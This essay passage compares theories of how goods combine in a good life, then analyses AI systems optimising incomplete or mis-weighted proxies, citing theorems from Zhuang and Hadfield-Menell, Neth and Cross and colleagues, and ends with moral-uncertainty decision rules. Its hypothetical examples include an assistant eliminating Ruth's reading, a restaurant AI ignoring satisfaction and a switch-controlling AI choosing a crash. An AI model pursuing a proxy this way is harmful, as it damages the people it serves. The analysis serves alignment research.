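Four more units of happiness raise well-being by 8.22 in a life with five units of success but by only 1.19 in a life with one unit, so the components are complements. Kerry, in the first row, is now much better off than Jerry, in the last. If Ruth had ten hours and each hour gave her one unit of either component, she would do best with five units of each.

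But the formula allows a sufficiently happy person to have an arbitrarily good life with only a tiny amount of success, which Sarch says the theory rules out. Even with no success at all, the exponent on happiness is about 0.54, and a number raised to that power still grows without limit as the number grows. Jerry could still overtake Kerry, though he would need 73 units of happiness instead of just over ten.

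Changing the units can also reverse the formula's ranking of two lives. Sarch holds that the size of the units does not matter as long as one unit of happiness is worth exchanging for one unit of success. A life with 7.5 units of happiness and 2.5 of success scores 7.71, which is lower than Kerry's score. If we measure both components in units 200 times smaller, the thresholds become 1,000 and k becomes 0.001. The lopsided life then has 1,500 units of happiness and 500 of success and scores about 2,541, while Kerry's has 1,000 of each and scores only 2,000.

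This happens because the same exponent enlarges a big number by a larger factor than a small one. Dividing each amount by its threshold before applying the exponents would solve the problem. Kerry's life would then score 2 and the lopsided life about 1.93, whatever the original units. But the scores would depend heavily on the thresholds, and Sarch says only that these should be not too far above zero.

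### Whether the combination adds anything

Hurka doubts that hybrid theorists have found a combination with any extra value. If someone reads poetry while enjoying a massage, the pleasure of the massage does not make the reading more valuable. The pleasure has to be pleasure in the poetry. Hurka concludes that pleasure in the poetry matters because it is a fitting response to something good, not simply because it is pleasant. Shame at one's own malice is just as fitting, although it is painful. Whether a response is fitting does not depend on how anyone feels about it, so Hurka regards fittingness as an objective good, a form of virtue. Hybrid theories are supposed to combine something subjective with something objective, but on this analysis both parts are objective.

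Hurka then argues that each part has substantial value alone. He considers a Picasso who painted only for money, and would have counted blades of grass if it had paid better, but who had plenty of other pleasures. Hurka thinks painting would still make this Picasso's life considerably better than counting grass for the same pay. Aristotle's physics was largely false, but if he took pleasure in what he believed was his knowledge of the laws of motion, Hurka thinks that pleasure was significantly good because it was the right response to such knowledge.

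If both parts have value, adding them may be enough. Suppose playing the piano well is worth 4 to Ruth, and her delight in playing well is worth 3 as a fitting attitude and another 2 as a pleasure.

| | Ruth plays well | Ruth does not play well |
|---|---|---|
| She delights in what she believes is her good playing | 9 | 5 |
| She feels no such delight | 4 | 0 |

Playing well adds 4 in both rows. On a moderate hybrid theory it should add more in the top row. Hurka accepts that it might, but doubts that we could tell, because each incomplete life already lacks something of great value. He also says that a balancing structure can explain why a joyless life of achievement seems so deficient. In such a life even a little pleasure would be worth more than another achievement.

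A defender of hybrid theories can reply by citing Kagan's distinction between how good a life is and how well off the person is. Picasso's paintings may make his life more admirable, or more valuable in some other way, without benefiting a man who would be just as willing to count blades of grass. When Hurka judges that Picasso's life is better, he may be judging the worth of the paintings rather than Picasso's welfare. The same doubt applies to Hurka's comparison with taking pleasure in someone else's happiness. Hurka finds no extra value when the other person really is happy, but that is a judgment about how good the whole situation is, not how good it is for one person.

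Friendship gives the hybrid theorist a better example than painting. Suppose two men have friends who secretly only pretend to like them. One delights in his friends, and the other hardly cares about his. If the friends became sincere, the first man would seem to gain much more, although neither would feel any different. Addition cannot explain this if both men gain an equal amount of friendship, but the indifferent man may gain little, because friendship involves caring about one's friends. Knowledge and achievement are better tests because they can exist without delight, and in those cases the extra value of the combination is harder to detect. A moderate hybrid theory is still reasonable, but these examples are not decisive evidence for it.

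### The order and meaning of events

The theories so far treat a life as a collection of goods, with little regard to when they occur. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) denies that the value of a life is the sum of well-being at each moment. A life that begins in deprivation and ends in a peaceful retirement might have well-being of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in its four stages, while one that begins in bliss and ends in misery might have 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both total 20, but most people would probably prefer the first. If well-being simply added up over time, a bad childhood would also permanently limit how good a life could be, and Velleman thinks nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography that way.

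Velleman thinks the value of a life depends partly on how its events are related. A politician's years of struggle might end in an election victory, or in a lottery win that lets him retire. His well-being could follow the same path in both cases, but only the victory makes the struggle worthwhile. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage may lead to happiness because the relationship matures, or because the couple divorce and one of them remarries. Velleman thinks the first life can be better even if the two are equally good from day to day, because the bad years were the foundation of the later happiness. If he is right, no formula that uses only the amount of well-being at each moment can give the value of a life, even if it adds a bonus for rising lives.

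This is compatible with adding up different goods. An objective-list theorist could count saving the marriage as an achievement, and an achievement can belong to ten years without belonging to any particular day. Hooker, following Hurka, holds that extended and difficult achievements are worth more than narrow and easy ones. A theorist who includes achievement in the sum can therefore agree with Velleman about the marriages and the politician. The sum cannot explain a preference for rising lives as such, but Velleman does not insist on that preference. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else about his life, would not mind which he got.

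Velleman's view gives no special support to variety. A lifelong struggle to master the piano could make a very good story, even if it left no room for anything else.

Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, combines a hybrid theory with the view that narrative matters, and calls the result "hybrid holism". On this view, both subjective and objective goods count, and they need not occur together, which avoids the main objection to radical hybrids. Later well-being can also redeem earlier suffering, reducing how much that suffering counts against the life as a whole.

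Bronski wants to answer philosophical pessimists, who argue that suffering outweighs well-being in most lives. Bronski argues that recognising more kinds of goods is not enough, because it may mean recognising more kinds of evils too. The answer therefore depends on the narrative part of the theory. If a life contains 6 units of suffering followed by 5 of well-being, the sum is −1. If redemption halves the weight of the suffering, the life scores 2 and is worth living.

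The same reasoning implies that later events can also make the earlier parts of a life worse. Learning that a happy marriage rested on deceit may spoil the good years as well as the present. So the answer to pessimism depends on how often later events redeem a life and how often they spoil it. The argument should also treat redemption as only partial. If redemption removed all the harm of suffering, we would have no reason, for a child's own sake, to spare the child misery that would later be redeemed.

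The table compares what the theories imply about how goods combine. The last column assumes that a person can divide a fixed amount of time freely and that each hour of an activity yields the same amount.

| Theory | Structure it implies | Is a corner solution possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A single good, so more total pleasure is always better on Bentham's version | Yes, with all the time going to the most pleasant activity |
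| Mill's higher pleasures | Higher pleasures outrank any amount of lower ones | Yes, with only higher pleasures |
| Desire theory, adding up desires | A sum over desires, which need not be a sum over goods | Yes, if the strongest or most easily satisfied desires are for one thing |
| Desire theory, ranking whole lives | Whatever ranking the person has | Yes, if the person prefers such a life |
| Objective list or perfectionism | None without further claims | Yes, if the goods are perfect substitutes |
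| Nussbaum's capabilities | A minimum of each capability | Not in what people are able to do, but possible in what they choose |
| Radical hybrid | Pleasure and objective goods count only together | Not with pleasure alone, but possible with one enjoyed pursuit |
| Sarch's Discount/Inflation Theory | Happiness and success are complements | Not between happiness and success in the ten-hour example, but one project could supply both |
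| Hurka's additive alternative to hybrids | Objective goods, fitting attitudes and pleasure each add value | Yes, unless diminishing returns or balance prevent it |
| Velleman's view | A life's value is not the sum of its moments | Yes, since one pursuit can make a good story |
| Bronski's hybrid holism | Subjective and objective goods count separately, and later events can change the weight of earlier ones | Yes, unless further claims about the goods prevent it |

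## Powerful optimisers with a missing good or a wrong exchange rate

People who try to improve lives usually optimise a simpler, measurable proxy for well-being instead of working from a full theory of it. The proxy can leave out a good entirely, or include every good but trade them off at the wrong rates. Either mistake may do little harm when someone uses the proxy to make small changes, but it can do far more when an AI system optimises the proxy as far as it can.

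### A good left out of the objective

Suppose Ruth's life contains knowledge as well as music and friendship, and each of her ten hours yields one unit of whichever good she spends it on. She spends six hours at the piano, three with friends and one reading history. Her welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, which is 5.18. She asks an AI assistant to plan her weeks, but because knowledge is hard to measure, she leaves it out and gives the assistant the objective √music + √friendship.

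The assistant might start by evening out music and friendship. That gives Ruth 4.5 hours of each, keeps her hour of reading and raises her welfare to 5.24. But the objective reaches its maximum only when the assistant cuts the hour of reading, leaving five hours each of music and friendship. Her welfare is then 4.47, lower than before she had an assistant.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the general case. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a lower bound, and more of any attribute uses more of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. A robot changes the world step by step, within these limits, until its proxy objective is as high as it can get. The objective rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

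They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy score, which doesn't include that attribute. Using the freed resource to increase a listed attribute would raise the score, so the robot would not have stopped there.

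This differs from the corner solutions of a weighted sum, which come from straight indifference curves. The square roots in the assistant's objective keep Ruth's music and friendship in balance, but no curvature in an objective can protect a good that is missing from it. The proof does not use the person's true welfare function, so omitted goods fall to their minimum whatever that function is, although how much this matters depends on the function.

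| Ruth's true welfare | Original week (6, 3, 1) | Assistant's week (5, 5, 0) | Best possible week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.18 | 4.47 | 5.48 |
| Product | 18 | 0 | 37.04 |

The theorem relies on the assumption that cutting an omitted good always frees something useful. But an omitted good can survive because it helps produce a listed one. Suppose Ruth's friends are musicians, and each hour with them raises the yield of every hour's practice by a fifth of a unit. An assistant that maximised only music would still send her to see them for two and a half hours, because she would then get 11.25 units of music instead of 10, but it would send her only for as long as her playing benefited.

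### When the harm has no limit

Having none of an omitted good may be a modest loss or a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Its condition is that, for every level of welfare, the set of states that are at least that good and satisfy the resource constraint is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes welfare below the given level.

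If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits a good and any level of welfare, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings welfare down to that level or below, provided the minimum for the omitted good is low enough. If the condition fails, this is false for at least one such proxy.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. To see how, we have to let amounts fall below zero, so imagine that enemies count as negative friendship, and that there is some equally unpleasant opposite of music. One unit of either good always costs one unit of the other. On the linear view, with a weight of 1.1 on music and 1 on friendship, an assistant that maximises music alone adds 0.1 to Ruth's welfare with every unit it moves. It can go on making enemies for her indefinitely, and her life keeps getting better. (If it maximised friendship alone, her life would keep getting worse.)

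Suppose instead that the marginal value of each good halves with every extra unit. When Ruth has ten units of music and none of friendship, another unit of music is worth about a thousandth as much as another unit of friendship. At twelve units of music and minus two of friendship, it is worth about a sixteen-thousandth as much. Each trade of friendship for music adds less to her welfare and takes more away than the last, so her welfare falls without limit. The same would happen if the assistant maximised friendship and ignored music.

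Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 states this in terms of a good's "sensitivity", which is its marginal value divided by the amount of resource that another unit uses up. The condition of Theorem 2 holds if welfare and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each good, and if each good's sensitivity never rises as its amount increases and eventually approaches zero. The amount of resource that another unit uses up must also stay above some positive number. The goods don't have to be complements.

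Sensitivity can fall because each additional unit of a good is worth less, or because each takes more resources to produce. So the theorem can apply even to someone who values every unit of music equally, as long as each additional unit takes more resources to produce than the last.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition, and illustrates the problem with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither amount can be negative, total value is x + y, and a combination is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best feasible combination has about 3.32 units of each good (2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10), for a total value of about 6.64.

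If someone maximises happiness alone, beauty falls to zero. Since 2⁰ is 1, that leaves 19 for happiness, which can reach about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25. This is a serious loss for someone who started with three units of each good, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with two units of each, a total of 4.

The compactness condition holds for any starting point, so it can't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. Theorem 2 concerns what would happen if the minimum amount of beauty were low enough. Here the minimum is zero, which stops the optimiser before the damage outweighs the gain.

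Neth also objects that the condition rules out any welfare function with a worst possible level. If welfare cannot fall below some number, every state that satisfies the resource constraint is at least that good, and the amounts in those states can be arbitrarily low. Yet optimising a proxy can still be harmful when there is a limit to how bad things can get. As an example, Neth applies an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 to the total x + y. The ranking of combinations doesn't change, and maximising happiness still eliminates beauty, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

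Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted good is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted good is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Combined with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from the one with three units of each good.

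Maximising happiness produces 2.40 less true value than the best outcome, so it is worth measuring beauty and maximising true value instead if the measuring uses up less than 2.40 of that value.

Both conditions also require less information about value. Actual Balance compares the present state with others, so it requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only that we can identify the best states. Someone who shares Hicks and Allen's doubts about measuring differences in welfare could accept either.

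Value in Neth's example is a plain sum, though the names may suggest the balance view. The best combination is balanced only because each extra unit of a good takes more resources than the last. Minimal Balance can also fail. If Ruth's welfare is her friendship plus 1.1 times her music, and an hour spent on either always yields one unit, her best week contains no friendship, so maximising an objective that includes only music gives her that week.

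Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well rounded. That seems right for most people in tolerable circumstances, and Ruth's original week satisfies it, since no week without reading scores more than 4.47. But Actual Balance is less plausible for people who are badly off. If Ruth had spent 9.8 hours playing the piano and six minutes each on friends and reading, her welfare would have been 3.76, and the assistant's week would have been a clear improvement even without any reading.

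### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the harm. One is to stop the AI system from changing the omitted goods at all. If the assistant had to leave Ruth's hour of reading alone, it would stop at 4.5 hours each of music and friendship, and every gain in its objective would be a gain for her. But it's hard to protect a good without being able to say what it is.

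The other is to keep revising the objective. At each stage, it lists only the goods with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the assistant leaves everything else as it is. In Ruth's original week, an extra hour is worth most in reading and least at the piano, so the assistant evens out those two, giving her 3.5 hours of each and three with friends. Friendship now has the highest sensitivity, so the assistant next evens out time with friends and time at the piano, at 3.25 hours each. Further rounds bring all three goods closer to three hours and twenty minutes, which is her best week. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best outcome if welfare is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

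A weaker guarantee holds for a robot that reduces omitted goods only to gain more of the listed ones. If the objective lists the goods to which welfare is most sensitive, small enough changes will raise welfare. Someone must then revise the objective before the robot goes too far, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can react.

As Neth points out, all this requires people to measure every good and its marginal value at each stage, and they used a proxy because they couldn't. Neth suggests a less demanding policy of optimising the best available proxy and stopping as soon as things get worse. Ruth could then have dismissed her assistant when her welfare began to fall from 5.24. She would only have needed to notice the fall, but she might not miss history for months, and something else might have made her life worse in the meantime. The policy also works only if the AI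 system lets people stop it.

### Every good listed, at the wrong rates

Adding the missing goods to the objective removes the problem in Theorem 1, but the objective may still trade goods off against each other at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives, called "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every good that people value. For example, true welfare might be 2a + b while the proxy is a + 2b.

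Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the feasible set is bounded, and it covers any welfare level below the best achievable. Some tradeoff proxy will eventually keep expected welfare at or below that level, however the optimiser works and wherever it starts, if and only if some point on the frontier has welfare at or below that level.

The proof constructs a proxy for any chosen point on the frontier. No other feasible point has at least as much of every good as the chosen point, so the region of all points with at least that much meets the feasible set only at the chosen point. Cross and colleagues construct an indifference curve that follows the edge of this region closely enough that it also meets the feasible set only there. A proxy with this indifference curve ranks the chosen point above every other feasible point.

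The damage from the worst tradeoff proxy therefore depends on the worst frontier point. If Ruth divides her ten hours between only music and friendship, her worst frontier weeks contain only one of the two. If her welfare is the sum of the square roots, such a week scores 3.16 and the best scores 4.47, so even under the worst proxy she loses less than a third of the welfare of her best week. Under the product rule, some frontier weeks score as close to zero as you like.

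Even then, the worst proxy doesn't always bring about the worst feasible outcome. Cross and colleagues show that it can do so only if the feasible set contains a point that has more of at least one good and less of at least one other than every other point in the set. They consider such sets possible but not very natural. Ruth's feasible set has no such point, because even a week of nothing but music has more music than an idle week and no less of anything else.

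In another example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind will lead it to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction completely.

The theorem establishes that such proxies exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know how often training leads to each kind of objective. Cross and colleagues consider assuming that simpler objectives are more likely, but the answer then depends on how we measure simplicity. Harmful proxies can also be simple. A weighted sum with slightly unequal weights is about as simple as an objective can be, and maximising it is enough to fill Ruth's week with one good.

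### Whether a concave objective helps

Straight indifference curves cause that problem, but requiring the proxy to be concave guarantees very little. The proxy 0.99 ln(music) + 0.01 ln(friendship) has strongly diminishing returns in both goods and never allows friendship to reach zero. Yet its best week has 9.9 hours of music and six minutes of friendship, which scores 0.99 out of a possible 25 under the product rule. By changing the weights, we can make a proxy of this kind select any week except the two extremes, and a weighted sum, which is also concave, selects those.

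Something similar is true whenever the feasible set is convex, so that its frontier never curves inward. For any point on the frontier, some weighted sum then ranks that point at least as high as every other, except where one of the weights would have to be zero. For instance, if Ruth's frontier is the quarter-circle x² + y² = 100, no concave proxy that values both goods will select ten units of music and no friendship, because at that end she can gain a little friendship by giving up almost no music.

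So a concave proxy also needs limits on its exchange rates for lopsided lives. Requiring reasonable rates only when the goods are evenly matched is too weak, since a weighted sum with weights of 1.1 and 1 meets that requirement. Suppose instead that whenever Ruth has more than twice as much of one good as of the other, another unit of the scarcer good must raise the proxy more than another unit of the plentiful one. On the straight frontier, moving a little time to the scarcer good would then raise the proxy's score for any week more lopsided than two to one. The optimiser must therefore choose between three hours and twenty minutes and six hours and forty minutes of music. The lowest score in that range is 22.2 under the product rule and 4.41 under the sum of square roots.

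This limit works because Ruth can exchange the goods one for one. If a better teacher tripled the yield of her practice, giving up a unit of friendship would bring her three units of music, and the proxy would have to weight scarce friendship more than three times as heavily as music to give the same kind of protection. Limits that are adequate today may fail when technology makes one good much easier to obtain.

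Cross and colleagues favour limiting the optimisation, for example with a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best options instead of choosing the single best. An assistant might rank Ruth's possible weeks by a weighted sum that slightly favours music. If it picked at random from the top tenth, she would get between nine and ten hours of music. Under the product rule, these weeks score 4.67 on average, compared with 0 for the week that the weighted sum ranks highest. Picking from the top half raises the average to 16.67. Milder optimisation helps here, but a very mild optimiser also gives up much of the benefit when the objective is right.

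### Whether value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that human value has more than one dimension for which, "if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null". When a reader pointed out that many human values would probably survive in most futures, another replied that this would be little comfort if we lost a single critical one.

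The claim that value is fragile is a claim about complementarity. On an additive view, losing one good removes only the value that good contributed, whereas under the product rule a zero for any one good makes the whole worthless. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares value to a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. It distinguishes fragility from complexity, the claim that a few simple rules can't summarise human values. Values could be complex without being fragile if many goods each added a little.

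Yudkowsky's examples support complementarity less clearly than they seem to. In one, a future without boredom consists of the same perfect experience repeated for ever. Diminishing returns can explain why that would be a waste. If repeating an experience can add only so much value in total, the billionth repetition adds almost nothing, whatever other goods the future contains.

Another future is full of discoveries but has no conscious beings to enjoy them. This looks more like a case of complements, but such a future could also be nearly worthless on an additive view, because without consciousness there would be no pleasure either, and probably no friendship. In a third example, people live in machines that give them wonderful experiences but no contact with reality. A hedonist would deny that anything of value is missing.

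In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith examines the broader claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to worthless outcomes. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong. Removing consciousness from an objective deletes an entire good, which is quite different from getting the weight of that good wrong by ten percent.

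The general argument for the broader claim is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options people ordinarily face. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of options, where the agreement may break down, so we may learn nothing about how an option scores by one set from its top score by the other. Carlsmith does not think this shows that an objective must be exactly right, because to show that we would need to know when and why the agreement breaks down.

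Carlsmith also notices that the argument has no obvious stopping point, since people's values differ too. A classical utilitarian, who might fill the universe with bliss, would want a very different future from a negative utilitarian, who cares above all about preventing suffering. If every small difference in values made a future worthless, almost everyone's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks a great many people would create a future far better than a worthless one. This is only a judgment, but it seems reasonable, and if it is correct, values can differ somewhat without making the future worthless.

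### A proxy that is close everywhere

Simple arithmetic limits how fragile value can be. Suppose a proxy is within one point of Ruth's true welfare for every possible week. At worst, it overrates the week an optimiser chooses by one point and underrates her best week by one point, so she loses at most two points. If her true welfare is the product, which runs from 0 to 25, even the most powerful optimiser using this proxy will choose a week worth at least 23, and so never a friendless one.

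The harm comes from proxies that are accurate for some options and badly wrong for others. One example is the weighted sum that approximated the product rule near five units of each good. It scores every ten-hour week at 25, which is within one point of the product for weeks with four to six hours of music, but 25 points too high for weeks with no music or only music. An optimiser that moved to either extreme to break a tie, or in response to a tiny error in the weights, would reduce the product to zero.

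An AI system can also cause harm when its values are wrong about only one option. Cross and colleagues imagine a system that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for a world that varies continuously within fixed limits. If a test checks only that a proxy is nearly right in nearly all cases, then however strict the test is, some proxy will pass it and still lead to the worst possible state. They construct such a proxy by adding a spike to the true value function at its lowest point, narrow enough that random sampling will rarely hit it. They concede that this proxy is not particularly natural. A limit on how abruptly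 values can change between similar states would rule out very narrow spikes, but we would have to know that the system's values obeyed it.

A small error in a weight can also become a large error in welfare when there is more to distribute. On the linear view, if the true weight on music is 0.9 and the proxy uses 1.1, Ruth loses one point by optimising the proxy when she has ten hours, and 100 points when she has a thousand. That is a tenth of her possible welfare in both cases, whereas under the product rule she would lose all of it by optimising the same proxy.

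### The future as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future for civilisation as a whole may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones, with little diversity, could then fall far short of what was possible.

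Whether value is a product or a sum depends on the scale, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to fix the scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if an even chance of the best future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

In their toy model, each factor takes an independent random value, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and a future's value is the product of its factors. With five factors, the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The table compares these results with those from averaging the five scores, to show the effect of multiplying.

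| Rule | Expected value | Score that one future in a thousand exceeds | Share of futures at least half that good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of five factors | 0.03 | 0.48 | about 1.5% |
| Average of five factors | 0.5 | 0.87 | about 69% |

Forethought supports the multiplicative model partly by pointing to wealth, which is distributed roughly as it would be if several causes multiplied together. But that example shows how causes combine to produce wealth, while the model is about how goods combine to make a life or a future valuable. A better example is a life that is going superbly except for severe depression or chronic pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a life may be much closer to an average life than to the best ones. That is plausible, but an additive view could account for it by giving freedom from severe pain a very large weight, or by including the enjoyment of everything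 else that is lost to depression.

The model's figures also depend heavily on its other assumptions. If the five factors always had the same value, perhaps because a society wise enough to get one right would get the rest right too, the expected value would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. The position of each factor's zero also matters a great deal, as it does in the Human Development Index. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the worst possible future would be as good as the average one in the original model.

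*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* draws the more extreme conclusion that, if hundreds of factors multiply together, the average future might have only a minute fraction of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future could then matter far more than ensuring humanity's survival, even if improving it were extremely hard. But the number of factors depends partly on how we describe them. If we divide happiness into two factors and let each vary between 0 and 1 as before, the expected value of the future halves, although nothing about the world has changed. To use the model, we need an independent reason to count factors one way rather than another.

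On the linear view, a future can also fall far short of the best, but for a different reason. If value is proportional to the resources devoted to good things, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resource. The best future is then a corner solution, with as many copies of that arrangement as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best arrangements are probably far more efficient than almost all others, so a vast civilisation of free and happy people might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

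If diminishing returns put a ceiling on how much value humanity can add, and that ceiling is low enough to reach, many different futures could come close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this depends on how the view treats bad things. If goods and bads have separate ceilings, a rich civilisation will be near the ceiling for goods, where more goods add almost nothing, while the first bads still count heavily. By their calculation, devoting as little as one part in 10²² of all resources to bads could then remove half of the future's potential value. They find it more natural to treat goods and bads separately, but someone might reasonably take this result as a reason not to do so.

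A very good future may still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. But deliberate effort helps only if it targets every factor that matters. If five factors compete for the same resources and a powerful optimiser pursues only four of them, Theorem 1 implies that the fifth will end up at its minimum. If that minimum is zero, the product of all five is also zero.

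## Choosing a mix when the exchange rates are disputed

An objective can have the wrong exchange rates because nobody knows the right ones. Suppose Ruth's advisers agree that her welfare is a weighted sum of music and friendship, with weights that add up to 1. They disagree about the weight on music, which could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Ruth has ten hours, and each hour she spends on either good gives her one unit of it. Whether doubt about the weights favours a mix depends on how she deals with that doubt.

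### Averaging over the weights

Ruth could average her welfare over the possible weights, counting the more likely ones more heavily. If the weight on music is w, a week with x units of music and y of friendship scores wx + (1 − w)y. Averaging over w replaces w with its average, so the result is another weighted sum. If the average weight is 0.5, every division of her time scores 5. If it is 0.51, she should spend all ten hours on music. The amount of doubt makes no difference, so she should do this whether she is certain the weight is 0.51 or thinks it could be anything from 0.02 to 1, with an average of 0.51.

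MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this kind of averaging for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They say we should choose the option with the highest average "choiceworthiness", weighting each theory by how confident we are that it is true. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. They argue that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and that it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently. They recommend the rule only where choiceworthiness under the different theories can be put on a common scale.

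*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) applies the rule to Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children is worth five times as much as one spent on soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d percent to deworming, her choice scores 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. The weighted average is 260 + 0.8d, which rises with d, so under the rule she should give everything to deworming.

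Averaging does sometimes choose a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly torn over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third has the best average, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. It ranks first because it is much better than the average of the other two, like a point on an outward-bulging frontier. Ruth's frontier is straight, so a mix is never better than the average of its two extremes.

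MacAskill and colleagues also apply the rule to well-being. According to some theories, objective goods such as knowledge benefit people in themselves, and no theory implies that they do harm, so someone who is unsure should promote them. This gives knowledge a positive weight, but Ruth may still do best to spend no time on it. Suppose an hour at the piano gives her 3 units of pleasure, and an hour of reading history gives her 2, plus knowledge worth another 4 if an objective-list theory is right. If she has 10 percent credence in that theory, an hour of history has an expected value of 2.4, so she should play for all ten hours. If her credence is above 25 percent, she should read for all ten.

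### Guarding against the wrong weight

Ruth could instead consider how badly each choice might turn out. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares two rules for people who have no credible probabilities. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available.

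| Hours of music | Score if music's weight is 0.4 | Score if it is 0.6 | Worst score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both rules give the even split. An all-music week could score anything from 4 to 6, while an even week scores 5 whatever the weight is. The rules give different answers if the range of weights is lopsided, say from 0.4 to 0.7. Maximin still gives five hours of each, because the even week is the only one that can't score below 5. Minimax regret gives six hours and forty minutes of music, because neglecting music could now be the bigger mistake. Manski prefers minimax regret because it keeps the choice close to the best one whatever the truth is.

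The case for diversifying is not decisive, even when the stakes are high. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease with two treatments, one of which works, though nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

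Neither rule accounts for how plausible each weight is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes correcting this by multiplying the regret in each possible situation by a number for how fully that situation belongs among those worth considering. Suppose Ruth considers only the weights 0.4 and 0.6, and multiplies the regret under 0.6 by one half. She should then spend three hours and twenty minutes on music. If she instead used the same numbers to average her welfare, she would spend no time on music.

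The rules also depend on how we scale the weights. If the two weights add up to 1 and each can range from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit of music is worth between two-thirds and one and a half units of friendship. We could describe the same dispute by fixing friendship's weight at 1 and letting music's vary from two-thirds to one and a half, or the other way round. The table assumes that Ruth gives the two extremes equal odds when she averages.

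| Scale | Averaging | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | every division ties | 5 music, 5 friendship | 5 music, 5 friendship |
| Friendship's weight is 1 | 10 music | 10 friendship | 6 music, 4 friendship |
| Music's weight is 1 | 10 friendship | 10 music | 4 music, 6 friendship |

The advisers disagree about the same exchange rates in every row. But when friendship's weight is fixed at 1, any week with music does worst at music's lowest weight, so maximin selects a week without music. Only minimax regret selects a mix on all three scales. If Ruth measures regret as a share of the best attainable score, minimax regret selects the even split on all three scales, with a greatest loss of one sixth of that score, but this measure requires a meaningful zero for welfare.

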